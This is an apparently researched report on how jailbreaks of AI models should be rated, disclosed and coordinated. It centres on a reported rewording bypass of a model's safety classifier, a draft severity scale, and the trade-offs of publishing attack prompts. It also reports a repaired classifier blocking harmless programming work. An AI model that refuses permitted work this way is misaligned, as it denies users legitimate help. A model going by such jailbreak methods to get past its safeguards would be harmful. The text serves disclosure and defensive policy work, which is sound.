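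Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a fix. It trained an improved safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says the model may still provide information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough to help an attacker.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's body for testing AI, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay from a newsletter for security professionals, credits CAISI with verifying the 99 per cent figure, but Anthropic did not claim that CAISI had verified it. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers only the technique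 in the report, so it is little evidence of how the classifier handles new variants.

Anthropic acknowledged that the repair makes the classifier block harmless requests more often during routine programming. In Luta Security's July post *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that defenders do this kind of programming every day. She expected other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive too, so that the government would not single them out.

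When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that it says could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. Unless Opus 4.8 also refuses, the attacker may get much the same answer. The classifier does keep the technique away from Fable 5's greater abilities, which is a benefit if the technique could otherwise have reached them. If Anthropic is right that it could not, the fix did more to satisfy the government than to stop attackers.

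On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Before June the government had no such power to approve Anthropic's releases, and an unnamed source had already told Axios that the directive amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

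Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the appropriate government officials, and share its new safeguards so that officials can test them. The US government may therefore learn of a serious jailbreak that a researcher reports to Anthropic. The company also promised to take part in a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities under the executive order of 2 June, and to give the government earlier access to its most capable models. Fortune (2026) interpreted the earlier access as an effort to avoid further delays to releases.

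### When does a bypass count as a jailbreak?

Fable 5 refused a request in one wording and carried out nearly the same task in another. Amazon, Anthropic and Moussouris largely agree on this, but disagree about whether to call it a jailbreak. If the term covers any way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak.

Moussouris rejects the word because the task was legitimate. Anthropic's position changed. On 12 June, according to Axios, its officials told the administration that the technique did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By 30 June the company was calling the technique a "reported bypass" and had trained a classifier to stop it.

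Anthropic uses its safety margin to reconcile these positions. The margin consists of requests that its classifiers block on purpose even though they are probably harmless. In Anthropic's terms, a minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside the margin, or occasionally an ambiguous one, while narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks get dangerous help beyond the margin. Anthropic classifies every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

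The distinction is useful because it lets a developer admit that a technique worked without admitting that it mattered. But the developer sets the margin. Outsiders could not have classified Amazon's finding in June, because Anthropic had not yet published the categories. Anthropic has since listed fixing simple or already known vulnerabilities as benign, which covers much of what Moussouris described, and developing exploits as high-risk work that the classifiers should block. The single demonstration in Amazon's report could arguably belong in either category.

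Resilient Cyber's essay describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. The proof does not excuse weak safeguards, because it does not show how hard a successful prompt is to find. But since every model has some jailbreak, finding one is a poor reason by itself to recall the model, and a government needs some way to judge how serious a particular jailbreak is.

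### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic proposed such a method when it restored Fable 5. It is drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with its Glasswing partners, Amazon among them. In the draft that Anthropic published in July, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
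- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, or "informational", without further scoring. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines whether the level is CJS-0, low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

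The assessor may raise that level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, such as an unknown critical bug in widely used software; nobody can block the jailbreak soon; or it becomes much worse in combination with another open finding. The rule prevents a developer from lowering an embarrassing result afterwards, but the developer can still influence the result when it assigns the four scores.

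Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials as CJS-0.

### Log4Shell as a worked example

Anthropic also uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021, to show how the rating depends on the date. The bug was in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

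Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of someone jailbreaking a model to find the Log4Shell bug. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the bug, this would have greatly increased an attacker's capability. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour gives an attacker nothing new, and the rating is CJS-0.

The published rules also show what happens if the finder posts the technique. Suppose that the jailbreak finds only Log4Shell and works on the first attempt with a single prompt:

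| Axis | December 2021, technique confidential | December 2021, technique public | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | Zero |
| Breadth | Zero | Zero | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponization | High | High | Not needed |
| Discoverability | Zero | Full score | Not needed |
| Result | Sum of two scores, which the assessor may raise | Sum of three scores, which the assessor may raise | CJS-0 |

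The assessor would have good reason to raise the result in either of the 2021 cases, because Log4Shell was an unknown critical bug in widely used software. Without the discretion to do so, the zero for breadth would lower the rating of one of the most serious bugs of the decade.

Amazon's finding can be rated in the same way. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the jailbreak added no capability and would rate CJS-0, or informational, even though it led the government to shut down a commercial model. Officials could have disputed that rating by arguing that the technique might work on harder bugs, but a further experiment could have settled the question.

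### How publication raises the score

Mitchell describes three levels of discoverability. At the highest, the technique is already public. At the middle level, testers can find it with ordinary effort. At the lowest, finding it takes specialist work and the reporter keeps it confidential. Anthropic's own text gives the full score to a technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be, and zero to one that takes months of specialist work to find "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

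Anthropic scores a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, weaponization and discoverability. If the capability gain score is above zero, the jailbreak's provisional level depends on the sum of all four scores. When a finder publishes a jailbreak that had scored zero on discoverability, that score rises to its maximum and the other three stay the same. If the new total crosses a boundary between levels, Anthropic rates the same flaw as several times more serious. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 however many people know of it.

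Giving a flaw a higher rating once it is public is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, because a jailbreak that thousands of people can already copy is more urgent than one known to a single careful researcher. But the rating then depends on the finder's conduct as well as the flaw, and a developer could point to the higher rating as proof that the finder did harm by publishing.

If a finder reports a jailbreak privately and tells no one else, it gets the lowest score for discoverability, so the developer may address it after a less capable one that somebody has posted. Attackers may already know the technique even if the finder stays silent, since other people independently found, or nearly found, both of the academic attacks on OpenAI's models.

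The "and/or" makes this worse, because a technique can be both easy to find and confidential. Amazon's technique was both until 14 June, when Moussouris published its wording while Fable 5 was offline. Before then, an assessor could have justified either zero or the full score. A better rule would score how hard the technique is to find, and would separately record whether anyone has published it.

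*Quantifying the Unruly*, from Mozilla's 0DIN, defines a jailbreak score that does not depend on whether the jailbreak has been published. The formula takes a weighted average of four numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by ten. The share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works and the average quality of the harmful answers each count for 30 per cent, the share of tested vendors it affects for 25 per cent, and the share of tested models for 15 per cent. A jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on half of the subjects and produces answers with an average quality of 0.8 scores 6.45 out of 10, both before and after the finder posts it. The formula does not include a comparison with other tools, so a jailbreak can score well for producing information that anyone could get elsewhere.

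### Has anyone adopted the scale?

On 22 November 2026 Anthropic's announcement still called the scale an early draft and invited comments. Neither Anthropic nor its partners appear to have published a revised version or announced that they had formally adopted the scale. The common rating that OpenAI mentioned in September may be the same project, but OpenAI did not name the CJS scale.

So far, Anthropic has tied few commitments to the severity levels. It promises to start work on countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. It also promises that a team will watch the main reporting channels around the clock, including its programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It has set no response times for findings at CJS-1, CJS-2 or CJS-3, so someone who reports one doesn't know when to expect a fix.

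Resilient Cyber's essay objects that the companies whose models are being assessed also own the scale, and would prefer that an industry body own it, such as OWASP, a non-profit for software security. The author acknowledges that he is a founding member of OWASP's rival scoring project, AIVSS, but the objection holds regardless of his affiliation. He also draws a lesson from CVSS, the score from 0 to 10 that the software industry uses for ordinary vulnerabilities. CVSS measures how bad a bug could be in theory and leaves out where the software runs, yet for years organisations used it alone to decide what to repair first. Similarly, none of the CJS scale's four axes covers how a model is deployed, although the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

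### Whom to tell, and how to answer

Amazon's report got a response within a day, while Barton-Cooper's report to xAI had received only an automated reply after about ten months. But few people who find flaws can reach the Treasury Secretary, and an independent researcher who wrote to the government in June 2026 could not have counted on the same attention. On 26 June, CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, was still proposing that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a standing process to receive, reproduce and rate jailbreaks.

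A finder who goes to a government also gives up control over the remedy. A developer would normally respond to a narrow jailbreak by adjusting a classifier, but the government chose a measure that cut off every user, including the defenders whom Amazon presumably wanted to protect. No public account establishes whether Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak before it spoke to officials. If it had not, sending the report to both at once would have had no drawback and would have given Anthropic a chance to test the technique before the government decided. A finder can also help both recipients by testing the technique on weaker models and harder tasks, since those results determine whether the flaw is an emergency.

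Anthropic was probably right that Amazon's results were minor, but it still lost its newest models for 19 days. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. The source was defending the government's decision, so the claim needs some caution. But Anthropic did eventually train the classifier, and the government then lifted the controls.

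When a developer publicly disputes a jailbreak, it helps to separate whether the technique worked from whether it gave an attacker anything new. On 30 June Anthropic conceded that Amazon's technique had worked and named the weaker models that could do the same, a claim that anyone with access to the report could test. Anthropic replied to Pliny that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak, but it gave outsiders nothing comparable to check.

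## Does publishing model flaws make people safer?

Publishing a flaw in an AI model informs both the people who might abuse it and the people who might fix it. Which group gains more depends on how quickly the developer can fix the flaw, how well the fix works, and whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Researchers have measured some of this for ordinary software, but for model flaws there is a useful theory and very little data.

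### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics replied with arguments from computer security, for example that attackers would soon build such a model themselves. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether such arguments hold outside computer security.

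Publication does less harm if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". It also does little harm if attackers can't use what they read. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

For defenders, the effect of publishing depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people will work on it after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow, and they reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish anyway.

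Software bugs do well on this test. A vendor can often write a patch in weeks that removes the bug completely, and customers' computers may install it automatically. For contrast, Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, which is expensive, and many locksmiths thought he was irresponsible.

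They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does net harm more often than publishing software bugs, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. For example, when criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, no software patch could have stopped people from trusting a familiar voice.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that gives people new abilities, such as work on text generators, and their theory fits jailbreaks less neatly. A developer can repair a model on its own servers for everybody at once, which favours publication. But the repair may be only partial, and if the model's answers help someone build a weapon, no software patch can undo that. A prompt injection that steals email therefore resembles a software bug much more closely than a jailbreak that draws out biological weapons advice does.

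### The case for openness

A company that knows a flaw will become public has a reason to repair it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* presents an economic model in which bodies like CERT/CC can use the protected period before publication to influence how fast and how well a vendor writes its patch.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied real patches and concluded that publication speeds them up. A 2016 Shape of Code blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, reanalysed their released data on bugs from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to repair publicly disclosed bugs than privately reported ones. The post suggests this was because finders tended to report the most dangerous bugs privately and vendors repaired those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it estimates that privately reported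 bugs took 35 per cent longer to repair, or 63 per cent in a later version. The difference was about 90 per cent for mild bugs and 13 per cent for severe ones.

The adjusted figures are doubtful. The blog used a Cox model, which estimates how likely a repair is at each moment, so a positive coefficient for private reports should mean earlier repairs, not later ones. This usual reading also fits the positive coefficient for severity, since the blog's view is that vendors repair severe bugs sooner. On that reading, a private report of average severity led to a faster repair in 2001 and 2002 but a slower one in 2003. The reanalysis is therefore poor evidence that publication speeds up repairs, and the original study covers software vendors of more than 20 years ago.

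AI developers probably dislike bad publicity as much as software vendors do, but the evidence is anecdotal. Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks of the Fable 5 suspension, while a private report to xAI received only an automated reply. But the pressure on Anthropic came from a government, not publication. Pressure can also produce a bad fix, such as a filter that catches little besides the published prompt, or one that blocks harmless work. A publication deadline may create enough pressure without giving attackers a head start.

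Publication also warns people who can protect themselves. A business that learns of a prompt injection can disconnect its AI agent from customer records until the developer fixes the flaw. A warning matters more when the developer is slow. Piao and colleagues cite an academic case in which even major providers responded slowly to a report about a language-processing flaw. A warning is less useful for a jailbreak that helps with weapons, because the potential victims aren't the model's users and can't change its settings. Finders can also warn other developers privately, if their agreements allow it.

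Publishing failures lets outsiders check developers' safety claims. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to boast about models that withstand outside testers, which gives them a reason to play down a successful jailbreak. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six findings, and that the recent average payment was $250, the minimum. According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust. But low participation or overly strict grading could produce the same figures, and OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why. The essay proposes that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, without the details that would help an attacker. This would let outsiders check whether the grading is fair.

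Finally, researchers can build on published attacks, as the team that extracted training data from ChatGPT did, and use them to test defences. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, raised a serious doubt about whether this argument holds for software. He could not rule out that people keep finding bugs in a program at the same rate for years, which would mean that each repair barely reduces the number left to find. Publication would then help attackers with little lasting benefit. Ozment later found evidence that the rate fell for the operating system OpenBSD.

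Google's view that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks is a version of Rescorla's doubt. However, safeguards can improve even if there are always more jailbreaks to find. The UK's AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Publication may not be the reason, since AISI also reports its findings to developers privately.

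### The case for secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that developers often can't repair model flaws properly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a flaw only partly, and that they can be expensive or make the system perform worse. After a partial repair, prompts that exploit the flaw are still useful to attackers. *Position* (2024) argues that adapting existing software disclosure processes to AI security is "doomed to fail" because of basic differences between the two fields. It describes some of these differences as easy to address and others as unsolved, including who owns a vulnerability.

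But partial repairs also weaken the case for an embargo that lasts until the flaw is fixed, because a full fix may never come. During the embargo, customers rely on a safeguard without knowing its limits. "Doomed to fail" seems too strong, since Microsoft repaired EchoLeak under the ordinary software process and OpenAI reproduces and retests reported jailbreaks.

Another argument is that a technique published against one model may work on others. Software vendors embargo details of shared bugs for a similar reason. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (jericho.blog, 2026) explains that one vendor's fix can reveal the same flaw in another's product.

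Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing program Samba, points out in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that language models make it easier to turn a software patch or an announcement into a working attack. He sees this as a reason for vendors to coordinate their fixes. This concern applies less to AI models that run on a developer's own servers, because outsiders can't compare the old safety classifier with the new one line by line and can only send prompts and see what changes.

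A technique that exploits a flaw in one model can also work on others. This justifies delaying publication, but it is also the best reason to let people who find flaws tell other developers. An NDA that forbids them from telling other developers leaves those developers' models exposed, and an attacker who finds the technique independently can try it on all of them.

The third argument is that a published transcript can itself contain dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, so that they can use models to solve problems with weapons and plan attacks. Such people may well be able to copy a prompt but not devise one. If the transcript includes weapons instructions, they don't need the model at all, and fixing the model won't help.

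Most advocates of openness accept this. It is a reason to withhold particular prompts and answers on particular subjects, but not to hide that a company's safeguards failed. It barely applies to flaws like a chatbot swearing when a user prompts it to.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

An embargo protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 2,600 software vulnerabilities and found that 12.7 per cent had been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the duplicate reports arrived within a month of the first.

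Herr and colleagues revised these figures because the first version of their paper mistakenly included some automatic duplicates and repeat reports from the same person in Chrome's records. The correction lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. An earlier study by Ozment, based on Microsoft security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, found a rate of just under 8 per cent.

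RAND, an American think tank, got much lower figures from a private collection of exploits (programs that attack a bug) for bugs the software's vendors didn't know about. According to CyberScoop, other people had found only 0.87 per cent of the bugs after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year, and 40 per cent after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and possibly unusual. Herr's team counted bugs that someone had reported to the vendor, while RAND's came from a group that wanted to keep its bugs secret and may have chosen ones that were hard to find. In their joint talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), Herr and Ablon stressed that the percentage also depends heavily on the length of time a study covers.

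All these studies predate AI systems that find bugs. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that several groups using language models were independently reporting the same bugs during the embargo. Bagnall estimated that perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs are now reported more than once. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an embargo that failed within hours because other people had independently found and published the same class of bug. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day, before the affected systems had a patch.

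Nobody appears to have measured how often people rediscover the same jailbreak. That rate may matter less than it does for software flaws, because an attacker who wants a forbidden answer can use any jailbreak that works. Research by one of the essay's two authors, Barton-Cooper or Gleave, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Keeping one of those secret, or fixing only that one, would protect very little. Working prompts are scarcer for a model that takes AISI's experts hours to break, so keeping one secret protects more.

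### A worked comparison with assumed numbers

The following example uses invented numbers to compare three choices. A researcher finds a universal jailbreak and reports it to the developer on day 0. She can publish the exact prompts that day, publish them on day 90, or never publish them.

If attackers find the jailbreak themselves, they misuse it once a day. If the researcher publishes it, more people try it and misuse rises to ten times a day. Attackers have the same chance of finding it each day, which adds up to either 10 or 50 per cent over the first 90 days. Misuse stops when the developer repairs the flaw, unless the table gives a different assumption, and the count of misuses ends after 365 days.

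If nobody publishes the jailbreak before it is repaired on day T, the expected number of misuses is T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ, where λ is the daily rate of rediscovery. The formula adds up, over the days before the repair, the probability that attackers have already found the jailbreak. λ is about 0.0012 in the 10 per cent case and 0.0077 in the 50 per cent case. Each day between publication and repair adds ten misuses.

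| Assumed repair | Rediscovery within 90 days | Publish on day 0 | Publish on day 90 | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30, whatever the researcher does | 10% | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Day 30, whatever the researcher does | 50% | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| Day 30 after immediate publication, day 80 under a 90-day deadline, day 365 with no deadline | 10% | 300 | 4 | 68 |
| Day 30 after immediate publication, day 80 under a 90-day deadline, day 365 with no deadline | 50% | 300 | 20 | 243 |
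| Same dates, but a tenth of the misuse continues after the repair | 10% | 635 | 279 | 68 |
| Same dates, but a tenth of the misuse continues after the repair | 50% | 635 | 296 | 243 |
| No repair within the year | 10% | 3,650 | 2,755 | 68 |
| No repair within the year | 50% | 3,650 | 2,775 | 243 |

Immediate publication is the worst choice in every row. Whether publishing on day 90 is better than not publishing depends on whether the deadline gets the developer to make a lasting repair. If the developer would otherwise wait a year, and its repair works completely, the deadline prevents most of the misuse. If a tenth of the misuse continues after the repair, publishing the prompts causes more misuse than it prevents. If the developer can't repair the flaw at all, publishing them causes far more misuse than not publishing.

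Raising the rate of rediscovery from 10 to 50 per cent means silence leads to more misuse but doesn't change the order of the choices, whereas raising it to 99 per cent does. If the repair depends on a deadline, silence then leads to about 345 misuses, more than publishing on day 0 does when the repair is complete. Even if a tenth of the misuse continues after the repair, silence is slightly worse than publishing on day 90, which leads to 337 misuses.

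The results also depend on the assumption that publication makes misuse ten times as frequent. In the fourth row, immediate publication would be better than silence if it led to fewer than about eight misuses a day. That could easily be true of a jailbreak already circulating among attackers.

The researcher could also publish less. Suppose a tenth of the misuse continues after the repair, and on day 90 she announces only that the jailbreak existed and how serious it was. If the announcement doesn't help attackers find it, the expected misuse is 10 in the low case and 43 in the high case, compared with 68 and 243 if she stays silent. This still gives the developer a deadline without giving attackers the prompts.

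The example leaves out the value of warning customers and other developers, which favours publication. It also leaves out attacks on other companies' models, which favour withholding the prompts. Its most important assumption, that a deadline makes AI developers fix jailbreaks faster, has the least evidence.

### What exactly should a finder publish?

"Publishing a jailbreak" can mean anything from a one-sentence announcement to a full transcript. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a publication's new idea is most useful to skilled attackers, who can work out the rest, while its ready-made code is most useful to unskilled ones. A jailbreak's exact prompts are like ready-made code because anyone can paste them into a chat window.

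| What the finder publishes | Who can use it | Safety reason to withhold it after a repair |
|---|---|---|
| That the flaw exists | Customers, governments and the public | Weak |
| How severe it is | Customers who must decide what to protect first | Weak |
| The class of method | Other developers and researchers, but also skilled attackers | Moderate, and stronger if other models still have the flaw |
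| The exact prompts | Researchers repeating the test, but also unskilled attackers | Strong while variants still work |
| The model's outputs | Anyone who needs proof or wants the content | Strong for weapons, weak for bad language |

Attackers learn little from hearing that a flaw exists, since they can already assume that every model has some jailbreak. For the same reason, the public learns little unless it is also told how severe the flaw is, how much effort the finder needed and when it was fixed. The published severity should be a rating made before publication, because publishing a flaw can itself raise its score on Anthropic's draft scale.

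Whether to publish the class of method is harder to judge. Saying that an attack hides a request inside a long conversation may help other developers test for it without giving attackers anything usable. But Amazon's technique against Fable 5 was so simple that describing it was almost the same as publishing the prompt. When a method is that simple, the finder has good reason not to describe it publicly until other developers have tested their models too.

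Many arguments about disclosure concern only the prompts and the outputs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept keeping both secret, and OpenAI announced AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol without the methods, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave are fairly close to OpenAI on what the public may safely know. They disagree with OpenAI about who may announce a failure and when.

### The view of the NCSC and the AI Security Institute

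In September 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, published *From bugs to bypasses*, a post on reporting ways past AI safeguards. It examines how far methods from cyber security can help. According to Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the post draws partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest in attacking AI agents.

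The two agencies broadly welcomed the bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic. They hoped such programmes would keep safeguards effective after a model's release, encourage responsible disclosure and give researchers practice. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, is misleading because the agencies supported programmes that invite outsiders to report flaws, which is different from supporting publication. They left "How public and open should such programs be?" for further research.

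The agencies also said that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, and that a developer without mature security practices may mishandle the reports it receives. They therefore want developers to review their own safeguards and deal with the first weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders. They also want programmes to have a clear scope and reports to be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers. They warned that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer.

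These costs are a good reason for a small developer to start with a modest programme, but a weaker reason for secrecy, since the developer has to sort the same reports whether or not the finder may later publish. Publication may even save work if it stops other people from reporting a flaw the developer has already fixed. But a famous jailbreak may inspire hundreds of minor variations, and someone has to check each one.

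### Do NDAs protect the public or the company?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that NDAs mainly protect developers' reputations, and they are partly right. Safety justifies keeping a biological bounty's questions, prompts and answers secret, but it hardly justifies hiding the fact that someone found a jailbreak the company has since fixed.

The developers also have a practical reason for secrecy. A broad NDA is simpler to write and enforce, and the company doesn't have to rely on each participant to judge what is safe to reveal. That is a reasonable argument in biology, where one mistake could do great harm. But the company could keep that protection and still let participants publish a short statement, which it would check for dangerous details by a set deadline.

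NDAs also spread through bug bounties for ordinary software, where no answer could help someone build a weapon. Legal scholars cited in the essay found that these NDAs were eroding the custom of coordinated disclosure. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Danger can't be the whole explanation for the NDAs, though some companies may have copied the clause out of habit rather than to protect their reputation.

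Fear of liability, which the essay suggests as a reason for unanswered reports, doesn't explain the NDAs well either. OpenAI and Anthropic both require open-ended secrecy in their biological bounties, even though they took opposite sides on a bill to limit developers' liability. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April 2026. Anthropic, whose spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", lobbied against it from the start.

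The claim about black markets comes partly from Anthropic, which has warned that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it. For software bugs, Herr and colleagues write that malicious buyers almost always offer more than the vendor. If jailbreaks are similar, a bounty won't attract someone who sells to the highest bidder, and an NDA doesn't bind someone who never signs it. Good pay and fair terms matter more to honest researchers, who might otherwise spend their time on something else.

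Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no example of a jailbreak sold on a black market, but they do have evidence of people publishing out of frustration. They report that many jailbreakers already post their findings on X rather than agree to stay silent indefinitely. They also warn that a vendor's legal threats or broken promises can lead to public disclosure, citing a researcher who publicly disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities. A developer that forbids even a short account after the flaw is fixed may lose some reports it could have handled privately, and first see the full prompts on social media.

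## Could an independent body or the law decide who is told?

A developer that receives a report usually decides alone which other companies, governments and customers to warn. For ordinary software, CERT/CC can make part of that decision when a flaw affects several vendors. AI researchers have built a tool that sends one report to many recipients, and others have proposed a coordinator for jailbreaks, but no such coordinator appears to be operating yet. Governments have begun to require developers to file reports, mostly about harm that has already happened.

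### How CERT/CC coordinates several vendors

A finder can report a flaw in any company's product to CERT/CC through a form with 13 required fields, and can do so anonymously. CERT/CC identifies the affected vendors, tells them privately, passes questions between them and the finder, and tries to agree on a date when everyone can publish. It then issues an advisory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave value this arrangement because no single vendor owns the flaw or can suppress the finding indefinitely.

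Suppose a bug in a shared image library affects four phone makers. Three have a fix within a month, and the fourth wants six months. CERT/CC's policy is to publish after 45 days whether or not a fix exists, though it can move the date for good reason. The fourth company can argue for more time but can't veto publication. CERT/CC can't order the company to write a fix, so its influence comes from being able to publish.

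CERT/CC's Allen Householder formalised cases like this in a 2022 protocol called Vultron. It tracks each case with a few yes-or-no questions, including whether the vendor knows, whether a fix is ready, whether users have it, whether the public knows, and whether anyone has seen an attack.

Several of these questions have no clear answer for an AI model. Longpre and colleagues note that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states because their behaviour is probabilistic. Most consumer models also run on the developer's servers, where users often can't see which version they are using. If a jailbreak stops working, a coordinator may not be able to tell whether the developer fixed it, whether the developer changed the model for another reason, or whether that attempt failed by chance.

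The coordinator also has to find out who is affected. With the image library, it can ask which products contain the code. With a jailbreak, either someone has to try the technique on each company's model, which may breach that company's usage policy, or each company has to run the test itself and report the result honestly.

CERT/CC has still published a note on two jailbreaks that affected at least seven companies' products, so the process can work. Another obstacle is that few AI researchers know about it. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were even less aware of coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security experts were.

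### What goes into a FLARE-AI report

FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre's team built after comparing existing reporting systems, prepares a report and can send it to several organisations. Its form starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused an incident of harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve sexual abuse material of children, real or synthetic?

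If the answer to the third question is yes, the tool stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime. Otherwise, the tool uses the other two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A researcher with an unused jailbreak would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, so the report should be classified as a vulnerability. A chatbot that might give bad medical advice to honest users, but hasn't yet, would be a hazard.

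The researcher then has to complete six fields. For a jailbreak that works on two companies' models, they might contain:

| Required field | Example |
|---|---|
| Reporter identifier | A code that doesn't reveal her name |
| System | The names of both models |
| Flaw classification | A way past the models' safeguards |
| Description | What she did and what the models did, without the dangerous answers |
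| Impact categories | Possible physical harm |
| Timestamp | 1 December 2026, 14:20 |

She doesn't have to give contact details, but without them a developer can't ask her questions. The form can expand to 30 fields if she has more to report. Steps for reproducing the flaw and statistics from repeated attempts would be especially useful for a jailbreak that works only some of the time. She can also record whether she has published the flaw or plans to. Recipients consider this information critical for deciding what to handle first, but of the systems the team surveyed, only CERT/CC's form and Google's collected it.

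FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other programs can read. The basic version uses JSON, a common format that stores each answer under a label, so a program can find the model's name without interpreting a paragraph. A second version, JSON-LD, adds links between the answers. It can record that a named model is software and connect it to its developer's web page. The tool can also convert reports into the formats that CERT/CC, CVE and some incident databases use.

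By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store the report on its server. The researcher can download the file and send it herself, or choose from dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators. The tool suggests recipients based on her answers and delivers the report by email or through a direct connection between computers. It is designed to send only public information to incident databases and the full technical details to developers.

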